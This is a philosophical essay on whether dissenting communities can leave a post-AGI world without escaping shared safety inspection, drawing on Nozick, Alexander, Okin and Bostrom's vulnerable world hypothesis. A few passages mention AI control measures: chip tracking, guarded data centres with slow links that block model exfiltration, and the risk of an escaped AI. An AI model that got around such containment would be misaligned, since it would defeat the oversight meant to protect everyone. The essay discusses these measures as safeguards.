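# Exit Rights and Breakaway Communities in a World After AGI: Can Dissenters Leave Without Breaking the Rules That Keep Everyone Safe?

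## What leaving means and why it can threaten a shared rule

An exit right is a recognised freedom to leave a community or jurisdiction, alone or as a group, and to join or found another. Political philosophers have long argued about such rights for religious minorities and breakaway provinces, and the question has returned in writing about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many writers who describe a good post-AGI world want dissenters to be able to leave it for a platform at sea, a self-governing enclave or a settlement off Earth. Many also want some rule that binds everyone, such as a ban on certain weapons or a limit on how capable AI may become, with inspectors to check compliance. It is not obvious that a world can have both a rule that binds everyone and a right to leave.

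Suppose a world has come through the arrival of AGI well. Its governments are decent, its people are rich, and an inspection treaty stops anyone from building engineered plagues or AI that nobody can control. Five thousand people dislike living there anyway, so they buy an island, bring their own AI systems and automated factories, and announce that they will live by their own law. They threaten nobody, but they turn away the treaty's inspectors.

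A century ago, five thousand people on an island could do little harm to the rest of the world. After AGI, a group's size is a poor guide to what it can do, because its AI systems and automated factories supply the expertise and labour.

### Three meanings of exit

The settlers have left three things at once. They have left a community, with its customs and neighbours, as a monk does when he leaves a monastery but stays in the same country. They have left a jurisdiction, so its courts and tax collectors no longer have authority over them. They have also left oversight, meaning that no outsider can check what they build.

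One of these can happen without the others. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries trace nearly all the world's AI chips, move them into licensed data centres, and send auditors into each other's sites. Each country keeps its own laws and so remains a separate jurisdiction, but both are subject to oversight. The planners also assume that a cheating government could hide about 1.5% of its chips, which would then escape oversight without anyone leaving the country.

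People who want to leave mostly want to get away from a way of life and the laws that go with it. The main fear is that they will also turn away the inspectors who check whether they are following the shared safety rule.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how leaving affects those who stay, in a 1970 book on decline in firms, organisations and states. Members who see things getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people in charge can see from departures that something is wrong, and can learn from complaints what it is. Hirschman thought that more exit mostly means less voice, since people who can easily leave have less reason to protest, and he noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile. In his example of a failing state school, the parents who care most about quality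 move their children first, so the school loses the people best able to say what has gone wrong. He later acknowledged that exit can also strengthen voice, as in East Germany in 1989, when the flood of emigrants led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. A credible threat to leave also restrains a government, provided that the government depends on its citizens, which is a less safe assumption once machines do most of the work. Hirschman's account treats the harm from exit as the loss of the people who leave, and does not consider what they might build afterwards.

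### Exit rights in current proposals

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted in June 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), sorts hopeful proposals into five overlapping clusters. Four of them involve using abundance to make cooperation worthwhile, keeping humanity's options open until people have had longer to think, reaching a settlement with AI successors, and having AI work out what people would want on reflection. In the fifth, "liberal pluralist futures", exit rights are "a key enforcement mechanism". Nobody may impose a vision of the good life on others, not even a superintelligence convinced that it has found the correct values, and people who are able to leave cannot be trapped. The survey's author finds this cluster the most attractive.

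Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, goes further and calls a world of many divergent communities "arguably" the closest thing to a consensus on what a desirable post-AGI society would look like. That consensus is within a small circle, since Ramsahoye's review covers effective altruists, AI alignment researchers and related groups, and the survey's author admits to drawing almost entirely on the same people. Still, these people are writing most of the detailed proposals, and exit is one of the mechanisms they propose.

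The survey also identifies a weak point in exit rights, that someone has to enforce them. If a powerful community stops its members from leaving, a stronger body has to intervene, and no community can be free to leave that body's authority. The author calls this a "non-exitable enforcement layer"; a plainer name is a common authority, which enforces the few rules no community may opt out of. The author thinks the problem probably isn't fatal, because liberal states already play this role for the groups inside them. Still, even the vision friendliest to exit includes an authority that no community can leave. The remaining dispute is over how many rules the common authority should enforce and whether it may inspect the settlers' factories.

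### How a departed community can matter to those who stay

The most obvious danger is an attack. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the biology that cures cancer could, if nobody is watching, also give someone a bioweapon or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). The scenario therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The islanders have in effect opened a zone that nobody monitors. The scenario also does not assume that the AIs of the 2030s will share human goals, so it relies on guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. An outsider cannot tell whether the islanders guard their AIs nearly as well. Even if the islanders mean no harm, an accidental release or an escaped AI would reach the mainland as surely as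 a deliberate attack.

The danger grows with time. The scenario's planners calculate that a government with 1.5% of its computing power hidden would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage, which is acceptable for a plan that aims to finish by 2040. But auditors in the chip factories keep that hidden stock from growing, whereas settlers with their own chip factories could add to theirs every year. Assuming that settlers would have such factories is a large assumption today, when only a few in the world can make these chips. Training methods also improve, so training an AI takes less hardware. Astral Codex Ten argues that once a university's worth of hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements that depend on checking become impossible, because anyone might have a few machines in a basement.

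A settlement can also be harmless to its neighbours but terrible for its own members. The children on the island did not choose to live there, and neither did any digital minds the settlers create (minds that run on computers and may be able to suffer or flourish). The usual liberal remedy is to let members leave the settlement too, but Ramsahoye describes closed states that get round this by manufacturing members whose values rule out any wish to go. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the same possibility for digital minds, and adds that the common authority could prevent it only by controlling what kinds of mind anyone may create, which would give it a great deal of new power. None of this endangers the people who stayed behind, but it gives them a reason to want inspectors on the island, however well they can defend their own coast.

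A breakaway community can also threaten a shared rule without any hostile act, by growing faster than everyone else. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year and a Chinese one that grows by 100%. The American economy multiplies by 2.5 each year and the Chinese by 2, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.25 a year. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years (1.25¹⁰), and "could easily crush its rival". The same arithmetic applies to the islanders. If five thousand of them start with an economy proportional to their share of a world population of eight billion, and grow at the faster rate while everyone else grows at the slower one, their economy will match the rest of the world's in about 64 years.

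Settlers on an island could not keep that up, because they would run out of energy and materials. A settlement among the asteroids or around another star would hit its limits much later, so outgrowing is mostly a worry when people leave for open territory. Outgrowing can also be cultural, when one way of life spreads until it displaces the others. On the survey author's reading, a liberal pluralist can object to this if competitive pressure leaves people no real choice, but not if they freely prefer the newcomers' way of life.

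Finally, the islanders' example can lead those who stay to stop complying. People often keep a burdensome rule on the understanding that others are keeping it too. Suppose ten communities are under the inspection treaty. One leaves whatever the others do, a second will leave once one has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. The first departure then leads all the others to leave. But if the second community would leave only after two others had, the process would stop at one departure. A small difference like this can determine whether a tolerated exit remains an isolated case or starts a collapse, and it would be hard to know in advance.

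Past agreements offer only limited support for the worry. To show that inspection regimes don't last forever, Astral Codex Ten cites the American-Russian arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last of them lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which survived barely two years. But those agreements broke down over quarrels between the main parties, so they don't show that a small group of leavers can bring down an inspection regime.

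### Four claims that cannot all be true

The dispute is easier to follow when set out as four claims. None of the writers above arranges it this way, and several would want to reword a claim before accepting or rejecting it.

1. Communities may leave, and are then free of inspection.
2. A small community could do catastrophic harm to everyone, despite their defences.
3. Given enough communities and enough time, one of them will.
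4. The world stays safe.

Each claim has some plausibility, and any three of them can be true together, but all four cannot. If claim 1 is true, some communities make preparations that nobody sees, so nobody can stop them early. Claim 2 rules out stopping them late. If claim 3 is also true, one of them will eventually go ahead, by design or by accident, which makes claim 4 false.

Claim 3 assumes very little ill will. Suppose that a thousand communities live outside inspection and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of the rest. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63%, even though almost all of these communities would go the whole century without hurting anybody.

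The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it halved every ten years, because communities grew calmer or technology grew safer, the total risk over all future time would be about 18%. That is still terrible, but it is bounded, and lower starting odds would shrink it further. Claim 3 is therefore a claim that the danger does not fade fast enough.

Claim 2 depends on whether the world is offence-dominant, with attack easier than protection, or defence-dominant, with the reverse. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that many arguments about which future to want may really be arguments about this. The paper favours pluralism only if the world does not inherently favour attackers. If it does, the paper says, centralised power might be unavoidable, and the best hope would be that the right people held it.

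Five positions follow, each weakening or rejecting one of the claims. The liberal case, which Robert Nozick and the blogger Scott Alexander built on a right to leave, keeps as much of claim 1 as it can, limiting it only through a minimal common authority that prevents attacks and makes sure people can leave. Those who accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some technologies could make civilisation vulnerable to small groups give up claim 1, because they think nobody can be exempt from oversight. Others fear a world without exits more than they fear defectors, who break a shared rule while others keep it. They relax claim 4, accepting some risk of catastrophe to avoid living under an overseer nobody can escape. Supporters of conditional exit narrow claim 1, so that a community may leave a society's laws and customs but is still inspected for a short list of dangers. Forethought's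 *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses an extreme version, in which every spacecraft sent to settle another star carries a superintelligent guard. Advocates of strong defences reject claim 2, or hope to make it false by building protection good enough that nothing the islanders do in their factories threatens anyone else's survival.

Claim 3 has no party of its own, although anyone who thinks that separatists mostly want to be left alone is already doubting it.

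## The liberal case: a right to leave as the foundation

The liberal case for exit starts from the fact that people want different things from life, and centuries of argument have not brought them to agree. A government that picks one way of life will suit some of its subjects and frustrate the rest, however wise it is. It doesn't need to pick if people can sort themselves into communities and no one may stop them from leaving. On this view, the five thousand islanders are using a freedom that everyone ought to have, and the people who want to send inspectors after them have to justify doing so.

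### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the classic version of the case in the third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The first two parts defend a minimal state, which only enforces contracts and protects people against force, theft and fraud. Many people find such a state uninspiring, but Nozick replies that it leaves room for everyone to pursue their own utopia at the same time.

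Nozick starts with a thought experiment. You have the power to create any world you like, along with the people in it. Those people have the same power, so anyone who prefers a different world can create one and move there, and some of the people in that world may leave it in turn. Nozick asks whether any world would keep its inhabitants. He calls a world stable if nobody living in it can imagine another stable world that they would rather live in. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that a stable world is a utopia because everyone in it thinks it is the best available. Nozick calls a world that anybody may leave an "association" and one that some inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin", according to the study guide SuperSummary.

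Nozick adds that you may not decide what the people in your world want, because you could then fill it with people who adore it, and its stability would prove nothing.

Suppose you create a world in which everyone else waits on you. The others will imagine the same world without you and go there. To keep them, you have to offer them at least as much as they could get elsewhere, and they have to do the same for you. Communities therefore compete for members, much as firms compete for workers, and nobody can exploit anybody for long.

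The right to leave pressures rulers to treat people well only if the community wants to keep its members. Once machines do nearly all the work, a ruling group could let half the population leave and lose little besides their company. Those who left would still be better off, but their departure would put much less pressure on the rulers to treat the rest well.

Because people differ, the stable worlds will differ too. Nozick thought it incredible that one society could be best for everybody, and even more incredible that we already know enough to describe it. He asked readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then to explain why plans made today would be any less comic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his alternative as a discovery procedure in which people try out communities and leave those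 that serve them badly, while others copy what works. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) concludes that a framework protecting everyone's freedom to join different associations is the closest to utopia we can reasonably expect.

The communities need not be libertarian. A commune may abolish private property and a monastery may demand obedience, if people joined freely. Nozick treated the Israeli kibbutz as a fair test of how many people want socialism, since Israelis were free to join one or not. He noted that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen it in the 1970s. He suspected that some socialists want to impose their system on everyone because they expect too few volunteers.

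That makes them what he called imperialist utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community. Missionary utopians want everyone to join but will only use persuasion, and existential utopians want only to live their own way. Nozick's framework thwarts only the imperialists, and even they lose less than critics have claimed. Bader points out that they may found a community and run it exactly as they like, but may not force others to join.

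In the thought experiment, creating and leaving worlds is free, as the blog post *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) observes. In the real world, people have to pay to move, and communities can invade each other. Bader concludes that staying is a sign of contentment only when nobody is forcing people to stay and leaving is cheap. So somebody has to prevent force, and perhaps somebody also has to pay for people's moves. Bader thinks paying for moves might require more than a minimal state, which is awkward for Nozick, who hoped that this argument would justify only a minimal state.

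### An archipelago with a government

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each island is a community whose authority lasts only as long as its members go along with it. The foundation is freedom of conscience. People should be able to live by what they believe is right, so they must be able to leave anyone who would make them live otherwise. Kukathas is warier than Nozick of putting a state above the islands, and he does not want one to reform them. In *E pluribus plurum*, subtitled "how to fail to get to utopia in spite of really trying", Kukathas (2012) also criticizes Nozick's own route to utopia.

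Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) is less austere. In this essay a wizard reveals an unmapped archipelago and gives a free galleon to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives sail off to found one community and social justice activists another. Some people who want to lose weight found a third, where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, and gives it these tasks:

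- UniGov keeps the peace, using a military to which every community contributes.
- It stops communities from harming each other indirectly, for instance through carbon emissions, and uses the military if they refuse to stop.
- It prevents "memetic contamination", Alexander's term for ideas and media that a community does not want. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others.
- It guarantees individual exit. Anyone who reaches a UniGov embassy gets a free ticket to another community, and UniGov burns down any city that tries to hold people back.
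- It protects children, through strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class in which a UniGov teacher describes the other communities and explains how to leave.
- It runs a capital that admits anyone, and supplies ships to groups that want to found somewhere new.
- It collects taxes, including an extra charge on people who use a high-tax community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

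The list of UniGov's duties above is longer than two descriptions of it suggest. Alexander writes that UniGov does "very very little", and *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a newsletter essay, describes its mandate as very narrow, consisting of protecting the right of exit. If today's eight billion people lived in communities of five thousand, there would be 1.6 million communities, each needing access to an embassy and lessons from a central government teacher. AI could do most of this work after AGI, but a government that teaches a class in every community on Earth would still not be small.

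### Alexander's world and the four claims

The liberal case is harder to defend if Alexander's islanders have engineered plagues, though this test is a little unfair because he was writing about less dangerous things.

Alexander's world nearly satisfies claim 1, that communities may leave and are then free of inspection. UniGov staff do visit every community, but they come on the children's behalf and have no instructions to inspect laboratories. A government that gives people ships to found new communities will end up with a great many, so claim 3, that one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe if it can, is at least as plausible there as anywhere. If the world is also to stay safe, claim 2, that a small community can do catastrophic harm to everyone, must be false.

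In Alexander's own examples, the harm develops slowly. An invasion fleet takes time to build, and carbon emissions do their damage over decades, so UniGov can wait until it sees the harm and then send the military.

Suppose claim 2 is true and one island has a laboratory that could release a plague. If UniGov waits until it sees harm, it will be too late. The threat of punishment may deter a deliberate attack, but it does much less to prevent accidents, because people don't expect to cause them. UniGov could treat the risk itself as a harm to others, as it treats carbon, and inspect the island, but this would mean giving up claim 1, at least for laboratories. Or it could hold that islanders who have hurt nobody are entitled to their privacy, and accept that the world may not stay safe.

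The first option runs into a worry that Alexander raises in the same essay. He distinguishes a strict principle of harm, under which the government may act only against violence and theft, from a loose one, under which it may also act against indirect harms. Almost nobody accepts the strict version. The loose version brings back the struggles that liberalism was meant to end, because each side can argue that its opponents' way of life does indirect harm. The idea of risk can be stretched in the same way. A plague laboratory is risky, but someone will say that a school teaching children to despise outsiders is risky too. A liberal who lets UniGov inspect the laboratory needs a principled way to keep it out of the school. Supporters of conditional exit propose the obvious candidate, a short, fixed list of dangers.

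### The authority that nobody can leave

People in Alexander's world can leave any community, but they can't leave UniGov. A community that refused to admit UniGov's teachers, or claimed the right to invade its neighbours, would soon face military force. UniGov is the "non-exitable enforcement layer" described in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, and Nozick's framework has one too. Bader says people can choose their association but not their "meta-association", the framework within which all the associations operate. That framework is imposed on anyone who would have preferred a different one.

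Bader also gives the best reason to think this imposition is fair. If Christians want to live among Christians and atheists among atheists, both groups can have what they want. But if each group wants the whole world to share its beliefs, at most one can succeed. Preferences about one's own community can all be satisfied together, while preferences about how other people live often conflict. An authority that protects the first kind and ignores the second is as close to neutral as it can get.

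The survey also argues that if a world of many communities turns out to be a mistake, people can still change course, whereas if somebody spreads the wrong values everywhere, there may be nobody left to correct them. I find both arguments fairly strong reasons to prefer this authority to a more ambitious one, but they leave open how the authority gets its power and who keeps it honest.

The authority that enforces exit rights must be powerful enough to overrule even the strongest community, which after AGI may be far stronger than the rest. The survey contrasts this with visions in which abundance gives communities enough incentive to cooperate without enforcement. Exit rights need courts, treaties or constitutions that can restrain very powerful actors, and the survey finds that liberal pluralists have said too little about what those would be.

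Nozick allowed that his framework might have no central authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Communities could then form a league to protect each other's members. But a league that can punish any community is as hard to escape as a government. The rule protecting exit must also be difficult to repeal, or the first strong majority will repeal it. The survey compares this rule to a constitution, which people can amend with broad enough agreement, but acknowledges that a rule that is hard enough to change starts to look like lock-in.

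In the first part of his book, Nozick also tried to explain what entitles the authority to rule people who never agreed to it. He imagined people without a state hiring private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominated a territory. Some people, the independents, would refuse to join and insist on enforcing their own rights. Nozick argued that the dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable methods of justice against its clients if it compensates the independents, for example by protecting them as well. The agency is then in effect a minimal state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this justification fails at every step.

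The islanders are much like Nozick's independents, and his treatment of risk is less favourable to them than one might expect. He thought a state may forbid some actions that only risk hurting others, as long as it compensates people for the disadvantage. Someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, for instance, should get help with the cost of travelling another way. By the same reasoning, a common authority could forbid the islanders to run a plague laboratory and compensate them by sharing the medicines it develops. Searching every building on the island to make sure they comply is a much larger intrusion, which a defender of the minimal state will find harder to accept.

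### Free exit and the containment of expansionist cultures

Ramsahoye revisits Nozick with AGI in mind, and worries less about weapons than about cultures. The analysis uses two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life over time, as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Each can be high or low, which gives four outcomes.

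| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: each community keeps its ways, but nobody can get out | Meta-utopian uplift: many distinct communities, with free movement between them |
| **Weak cultures** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identity and nothing comes in to revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the others |

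Only the top right outcome is the goal, and Aaron Aggarwal's article explains why it is hard to reach. A community can protect itself from a spreading culture by closing its borders and filtering what its members see, but the same measures trap the members and keep out ideas that might improve the community. Opening up again lets the spreading culture back in. Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem and thinks any solution depends on defences that are selective rather than total.

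Ramsahoye nevertheless wants people to be free to move between communities and dissatisfied groups to be free to found new ones, but also requires the system to contain expansionist cultures, those that want to spread their values to everyone. If containment proves impossible because techniques of mass persuasion advance faster than the defences against them, Ramsahoye would exclude such cultures from the system or even eliminate them, which is startling in a proposal for a world of many cultures.

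The two demands are partly compatible. If containment means stopping force, it matches Nozick's treatment of imperialists and leaves everyone free to move. The demands conflict when expansion is peaceful. Suppose a community of five thousand decides by majority vote and must admit anyone who wants to come. An expansionist culture can send 5,001 settlers and vote in its own laws. So a right to enter any community is incompatible with a right to remain distinct. Alexander's arrangement works better because his communities may turn immigrants away, while the capital takes everyone. People then always have somewhere to go, though it may not be where they wanted.

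Ideas can be handled in a similar way, up to a point. Alexander lets communities shut out foreign media but makes every child attend UniGov's class. In Aggarwal's terms this is a selective defence, since it lets in news of the exits while keeping out propaganda. But UniGov decides what counts as propaganda, and a strict religious community may well see a class about the attractions of other islands as propaganda.

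Free exit and containment conflict directly when a whole group wants to leave. A culture that wants to spread will be especially keen to found settlements on open territory, where nobody is in its way. Free exit would allow this, but containment would forbid the group to leave, or to grow once it got there. An authority can't settle the conflict by staying neutral, because it has to judge a group's intentions before the group has done anything to anyone, and Ramsahoye concedes that an expansionist culture might hide its intentions to be included.

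### Members who cannot afford to leave

Critics of exit rights have worried at least as much about people inside the departing community as about those outside it. They have worried especially about women, children and dissenters within the community, whom political theorists call internal minorities.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in 2002 that a formal right to leave does little for many women in traditional communities. Girls there often get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and learn from childhood to defer to men. As a result, the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to do so. Because nobody expects them to go, they also have little influence if they stay. Okin added that many would not want to leave, since it would mean giving up their family and their faith, and she saw no reason why women should have to give up both to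 be treated fairly.

Brian Barry, another political philosopher, argued in his 2001 book *Culture and Equality* that a liberal state should act on only some of the losses people suffer when they leave a group. Some losses come with leaving itself, such as losing the sacraments when one leaves a church. Others arise because former friends exercise their own freedom and stop calling. Barry thought the state should leave both alone. But he thought it should step in when a group harms a former member in a way it has no right to, such as by ruining their livelihood.

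Hutterites are Christians who hold all property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a claim by several men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for joining another church. They had worked there for years, owned nothing, and wanted a share of the colony's assets. The court turned them down because, under the colony's rules, everything belonged to the colony. Anyone thinking of leaving such a place knows they will start again with nothing.

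Kukathas has two replies. First, people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by going. A manager on an enormous salary gives up a lot by resigning, but she is still free to resign. Members of a community are free in the same way as long as nobody stops them from going and a wider society is willing to take them in. Second, a state strong enough to make every community treat its members well is also strong enough to crush the communities it dislikes, and it may be wrong about what is good for people. Australian officials removed Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, and many of those officials believed they were rescuing the children.

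The first reply seems weak because the manager has savings, an education and other offers, which the women Okin describes lack. The second reply is much better, and we should take it seriously in a world where governments have just become very powerful. But it is a stronger objection to sweeping powers to reform communities than to modest help for people who have already decided to leave.

In his 2005 essay "Beyond Exit Rights", the Canadian philosopher Daniel Weinstock argued that the discussion should move beyond the right to leave. There is a good case for this, because no grant or school can make it painless to leave a community that has given someone their sense of who they are. People in that position may need a say in how the community is run more than they need a way to leave.

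Alexander's UniGov falls between Okin and Kukathas. If a thirty-year-old woman with four children and no money wanted to leave one of his islands, UniGov would already have told her that other places exist, and it would fly her out for free and guarantee her a home in the capital. That is far more than Kukathas would provide, but she would not get a share of the property she helped to build up, and Alexander doesn't say who would keep the children. He also doubts that exit rights accomplish much on their own. Americans can move between fifty states with different laws, or try to move to Canada, but hardly any do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and friends where they are. In his view, only very poor refugees and very rich jet-setters can really leave their countries behind.

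AGI could help with the material barriers to leaving. In a rich world, giving every leaver a house, an income and a patient tutor would cost little, and it would meet much of Barry's concern and some of Okin's. AGI would do less about what people have learned to want, and a community could also use it to shape those wants by giving each child an AI companion that spends eighteen years making the outside world sound frightening.

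A subtler difficulty is whether people can sign away their freedom to leave. Bader notes that Nozick's theory of rights lets them, so a community may hold a member to a contract to stay. Nozick's argument about utopia implies the opposite, since someone who now wants to go is no longer in the best community for them, whatever they once signed. The islanders' charter might bind its signatories for thirty years, perhaps so that the settlement can't lose its only surgeon. A common authority would have to decide whether to enforce that term, and Nozick's book supports both answers. The charter could not bind the children, because they never signed it.

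### Children and minds made to stay

Children are the hardest human case for the liberal position, because somebody has to shape their wishes before they can choose anything. Alexander calls "think of the children" UniGov's most important task and admits he has no perfect solution. A young child may not know that leaving is possible, or may have learned that wanting to leave is wicked. The compulsory class he proposes deals with ignorance better than with guilt. It also gives outsiders a standing right to enter every community and talk to its children, even in a world built on leaving communities alone.

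Leaving is even harder for digital minds. A person can walk to the embassy, but a digital mind needs a computer elsewhere to run on, a connection to travel over, and the cooperation of whoever controls the machine it is on now. The slow links that stop thieves from copying an AI out of a guarded data centre would also keep in a digital mind that has a right to leave. The owner may also keep a copy, in which case one mind reaches the embassy while another with the same memories and the same wish to leave stays behind.

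Or the community may create minds that never want to leave. Nozick forbade the creators of imaginary worlds to decide what their inhabitants want, because that would make his thought experiment pointless, but the makers of digital minds could do it in reality. Bader points out that Nozick's definition of utopia depends only on whether people would now rather be somewhere else, not on how they came to feel that way. A community that brainwashed its members into contentment would therefore qualify, as would one that killed everyone who was dissatisfied. Bader raises these cases as problems for Nozick's argument, since in Nozick's wider theory people have rights against such treatment. With digital minds they are also practical possibilities, because the owner of the computer can edit or delete a mind without anyone else noticing.

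A defender of exit rights could respond by turning Nozick's restriction into a law against designing minds to be content with whatever happens to them. Such a law would be hard to write, because parents also try to raise children who will love the family's way of life, and a mind that enjoys its work is not obviously a victim. Outsiders would also be unable to enforce it.

The islanders won't let anyone inspect their community. If they mistreat their human members, the news will probably get out, because sooner or later someone will escape and talk. Leaving therefore also protects the people who stay. If the members are digital minds, the news may never get out. The islanders could run a large population of them in one locked building, working without rest or in constant distress, and delete any that complained. There would be no refugees or bodies to reveal the abuse, and from the mainland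 the building would look the same as one full of happy minds that had never wanted to leave. Inspectors with access to the machines might be able to tell the difference, though nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a digital mind is suffering.

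## The case that no one may be beyond oversight

The islanders' locked building could just as easily hold a plague laboratory, which could endanger people far from the island, and nobody outside could tell. Some people would therefore refuse every request for exemption from inspection, even from communities that seem harmless and very probably are.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for this position is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity hasn't drawn one so far to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it is drawn.

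He illustrates the danger by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep this secret, but physics students would soon work it out. Governments could also confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty would remain in attics and rubbish heaps. Harsh punishment would deter most people, but a few nihilists and extortionists would go ahead anyway, along with some who just wanted to see what would happen, and a few hundred of them could destroy a few hundred cities.

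The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

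- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

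Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways devastation could happen. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction has become so easy that a few malicious people can cause it, as with the easy bomb. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous damage, for instance because whichever state launches its missiles first would survive the war. In Type-2b, huge numbers of people each do a little damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, responsible people use a technology with a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

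An authority like Scott Alexander's UniGov, which steps in once it sees harm, could cope with Type-2b vulnerabilities, where Bostrom notes that it is tolerable if a few polluters escape punishment. Type-1 vulnerabilities are the problem for a right to leave. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and five thousand islanders with their own AI systems would have more than enough people to do it. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear device, but he expects civilisation to fall within a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

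### Why the remedy has to reach everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping technological development would require inventors everywhere to stop work, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones would still help, but if the dangerous technology has a lasting advantage, this would only delay the danger.

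Changing people's motives would do little against a Type-1 danger. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Devastating civilisation with a new weapon might take one such person or thousands, and nobody knows which in advance. Halving their number helps only if it leaves too few to cause the devastation when there would otherwise have been enough.

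That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks some dangers require both. Police have to catch people while they are still preparing, because the threat of punishment won't deter some of them. Global governance is needed because a state may decline to police its own territory that closely. Bostrom argues that if a single malicious use of a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without the necessary controls. A state that refused them because it valued privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it was admirably run in other respects.

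Bostrom is writing about existing states, but his argument applies just as well to the islanders, who want the world to recognise a place where nobody checks what people do. They could avoid surveillance under his argument, because he would accept any mechanism that prevented malicious use almost perfectly. But outsiders would have to confirm that the islanders' mechanism worked, which probably means letting somebody in.

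Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what thorough policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers. Citizens may take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors.

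He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 illustrates what would be affordable, and he doesn't derive it from the price of a working system. At that rate, tagging all the islanders would cost $700,000 a year, so the authorities would have little financial reason to leave them out.

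Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He warns that such a system could help despots put down rebellions and help a dominant ideology drive out dissent, and that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal its mistakes. These dangers make up much of the case that a world without exits is worse than a world with a few defectors, but he does not say whether the protection is worth them. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring certain laboratories more closely and leaving DNA synthesis to a few supervised companies, though these would protect against only some black balls. Full surveillance would take years to build, and a discovery could give only days of warning, so he also raises the option of building the system early and leaving it mostly idle. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression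 that only needs someone to switch it on.

His argument is narrower than the freedom tag might suggest. It supports having the ability to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, but not policing unpopular religions or schools. This only partly answers the liberal worry that officials will stretch the idea of risk to cover whatever they dislike, because cameras that can monitor laboratories could also be used to monitor classrooms.

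### How small risks add up

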